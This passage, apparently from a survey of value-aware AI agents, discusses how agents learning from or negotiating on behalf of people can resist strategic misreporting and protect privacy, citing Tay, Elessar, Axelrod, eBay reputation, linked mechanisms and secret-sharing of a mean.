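This condition is hard to meet. If benefits run from 0 to 10, the demonstration has to matter more than ten times as much as the agent's later action. If benefits don't have to be whole numbers, β may need to be much higher, because a person who is nearly indifferent between two options loses almost nothing by demonstrating the wrong one. β also falls as the agent acts more often on what it learned, so the remedy is weakest for an assistant that people train briefly and then use for years.

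A smaller β can still help. When three people vote on three options and voting has no direct consequences, a voter's best choice depends on the others' votes for one third of possible preferences. That share falls to one ninth when β is 1. In a simulated grid world with two people, the strategic person became honest once β passed about 100, and total benefit rose.

Fickinger and colleagues use Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot released in 2016, to show the danger of learning from people who face no consequences for what they teach. In less than 24 hours, pranksters on Twitter taught Tay to make racist remarks. The researchers think this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have had consequences for them.

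Honest demonstrations still reveal only what people like best. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. The researchers therefore propose an agent that lets a person's choice take effect only the first time they make it, so that people move down their rankings. In the worst case, the total benefit still falls short of the best possible by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options. The researchers tested only simple problems, and they describe preventing manipulation by several users as an open problem.

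Whether people or agents report their values honestly can also depend on rules set by others. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) shows that when several parties each design a rule to get honest reports, an arbitrarily small change in one party's rule can make another party's rule stop working.

### When a considerate agent deals with a selfish one

An agent that accommodates other people's values gives them a reason to overstate those values. In *Elessar* (2020), Ajmeri and colleagues let users weight their own values. Harold's weight of 4 for privacy led Frank's agent to tell only Grace where they were. If Harold's true weight were 1, the same as for his other values, the calculation would favour sharing with everyone. By reporting 4, he would get the outcome he wanted and leave Frank worse off. This lie would not affect an agent that served only Frank, because that agent would ignore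 Harold's weights.

Making everyone's weights add up to the same total wouldn't stop Harold from overstating how much he values privacy. Each of his other three values does equally well under every action, so he could move all their weight to privacy without making them do any worse.

Sanctions can deter such lies if someone finds out. If Harold posts his own pictures from Times Square that evening, Frank has reason to give Harold's next objection less weight. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Tit for Tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, won both. An agent could similarly start out considerate and remain so only towards those who reciprocate. But Axelrod's programs had access to their partners' past moves, while Frank's agent can rarely tell what Harold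 truly values.

Deterrence also requires people to meet again. Suppose a lie at the airport lift saves three minutes, and a known liar waits one extra minute at every later meeting. If there is always a 90% chance of another meeting, the liar can expect nine more and loses six minutes overall, on average. If the chance is 50%, the liar can expect only one more and saves two minutes overall.

A shared record can let people check the reputation of strangers. Paul Resnick and colleagues reported in 2006 that an established eBay seller got about 8% more for vintage postcards under his usual account name than under new ones. But people can often escape a bad record by opening a new account, and a record of who conceded to whom is itself sensitive information.

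When the same users face many decisions, an agent can limit how often each user claims to feel strongly. If Julia can mark the camera as very important on only ten evenings a month, she will want to save those claims for the evenings when she minds most. The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that linking many similar decisions this way can bring the results close to those of full honesty. The limit has to match how often people really feel strongly, so it would be unfair to Julia if she minded that much every night.

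Verification works best for facts. Reichert and colleagues' robot can check a boarding pass, but no document shows how much Harold minds being seen. Economists also study partial verification, where a system catches only lies that are far from the truth. An agent might notice when someone claims to put privacy above everything yet publishes daily videos of his home, but it couldn't tell whether a person's weight on privacy is 0.8 or 0.9.

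### What an honest profile gives away

The other side can exploit an honest value profile just as it can exploit a revealed price limit. A railway that knew Charlie put safety first could charge him more for emergency tracking, and someone who knew that Mark wanted to seem nice could press him for a discount.

A profile can also expose its owner outside the negotiation. A high weight for religiosity suggests a person's faith, and a strong objection to photographs may suggest that someone is hiding. Even if the profile isn't disclosed, another agent can infer these things from offers by using a Bayesian model of its negotiating partner.

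Liscio and colleagues argue that value inference is legitimate only if people consent to it. They also favour a broader idea of consent, from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, under which consent depends on whether an action accords with a person's values as well as on whether the person gave permission. Applying this idea to profiling is circular, because Charlie's agent would have to infer what the woman values to judge whether she would agree to the inference.

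The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 counts automated predictions of a person's preferences as profiling. Consent is only one of the legal grounds for processing personal data. The regulation exempts purely household activities, but in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a similar exemption in the previous law did not cover a home security camera filming a public street. The current exemption might not cover an agent that studies strangers on a railway platform either.

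Agents can often manage with less information. RobEthiChor's robots disclose one condition at a time and may stop early. An agent can make a request, such as "crop her out", without giving the reason, although this makes it harder for the other side to suggest a better solution. The home agent needs only yes-or-no answers to find a median. It could ask the flatmates whether their weight for privacy is above 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. It would learn that the median lies between 0.125 and 0.25, but all it would learn about Julia is that her weight is above 0.5.

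A group can use cryptography to calculate a mean without revealing individual reports. Each flatmate's agent splits its user's weight into three random numbers that add up to it. Julia's 0.9 might become 5.1, −2.6 and −1.6. Her agent keeps one number and sends one to each of the other two agents, which do the same with their users' weights. Every agent then publishes only the sum of the numbers it holds. The three sums add up to 1.2, so the mean is 0.4. In 2008, about 1,200 Danish sugar-beet farmers used a more elaborate method of this kind to set a market price without revealing their bids.

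With only three people, some information still leaks, since Julia can subtract her own weight from the total and learn that the other two add up to 0.3. Hiding the reports also makes them harder to check, and people can still gain by exaggerating when the result is a mean. A secret median is better protected against this, because users with single-peaked preferences have no reason to lie.

The woman on the platform needs to be believed without explaining herself. A court or a shelter could give her agent a digital certificate containing only the instruction that others must not photograph her. But if the certificate were available only to people in danger, showing it would reveal that she was in danger. If anyone could get one by asking, she would be hidden among the other holders, but the certificate would no longer prove that she needed it more than they did.
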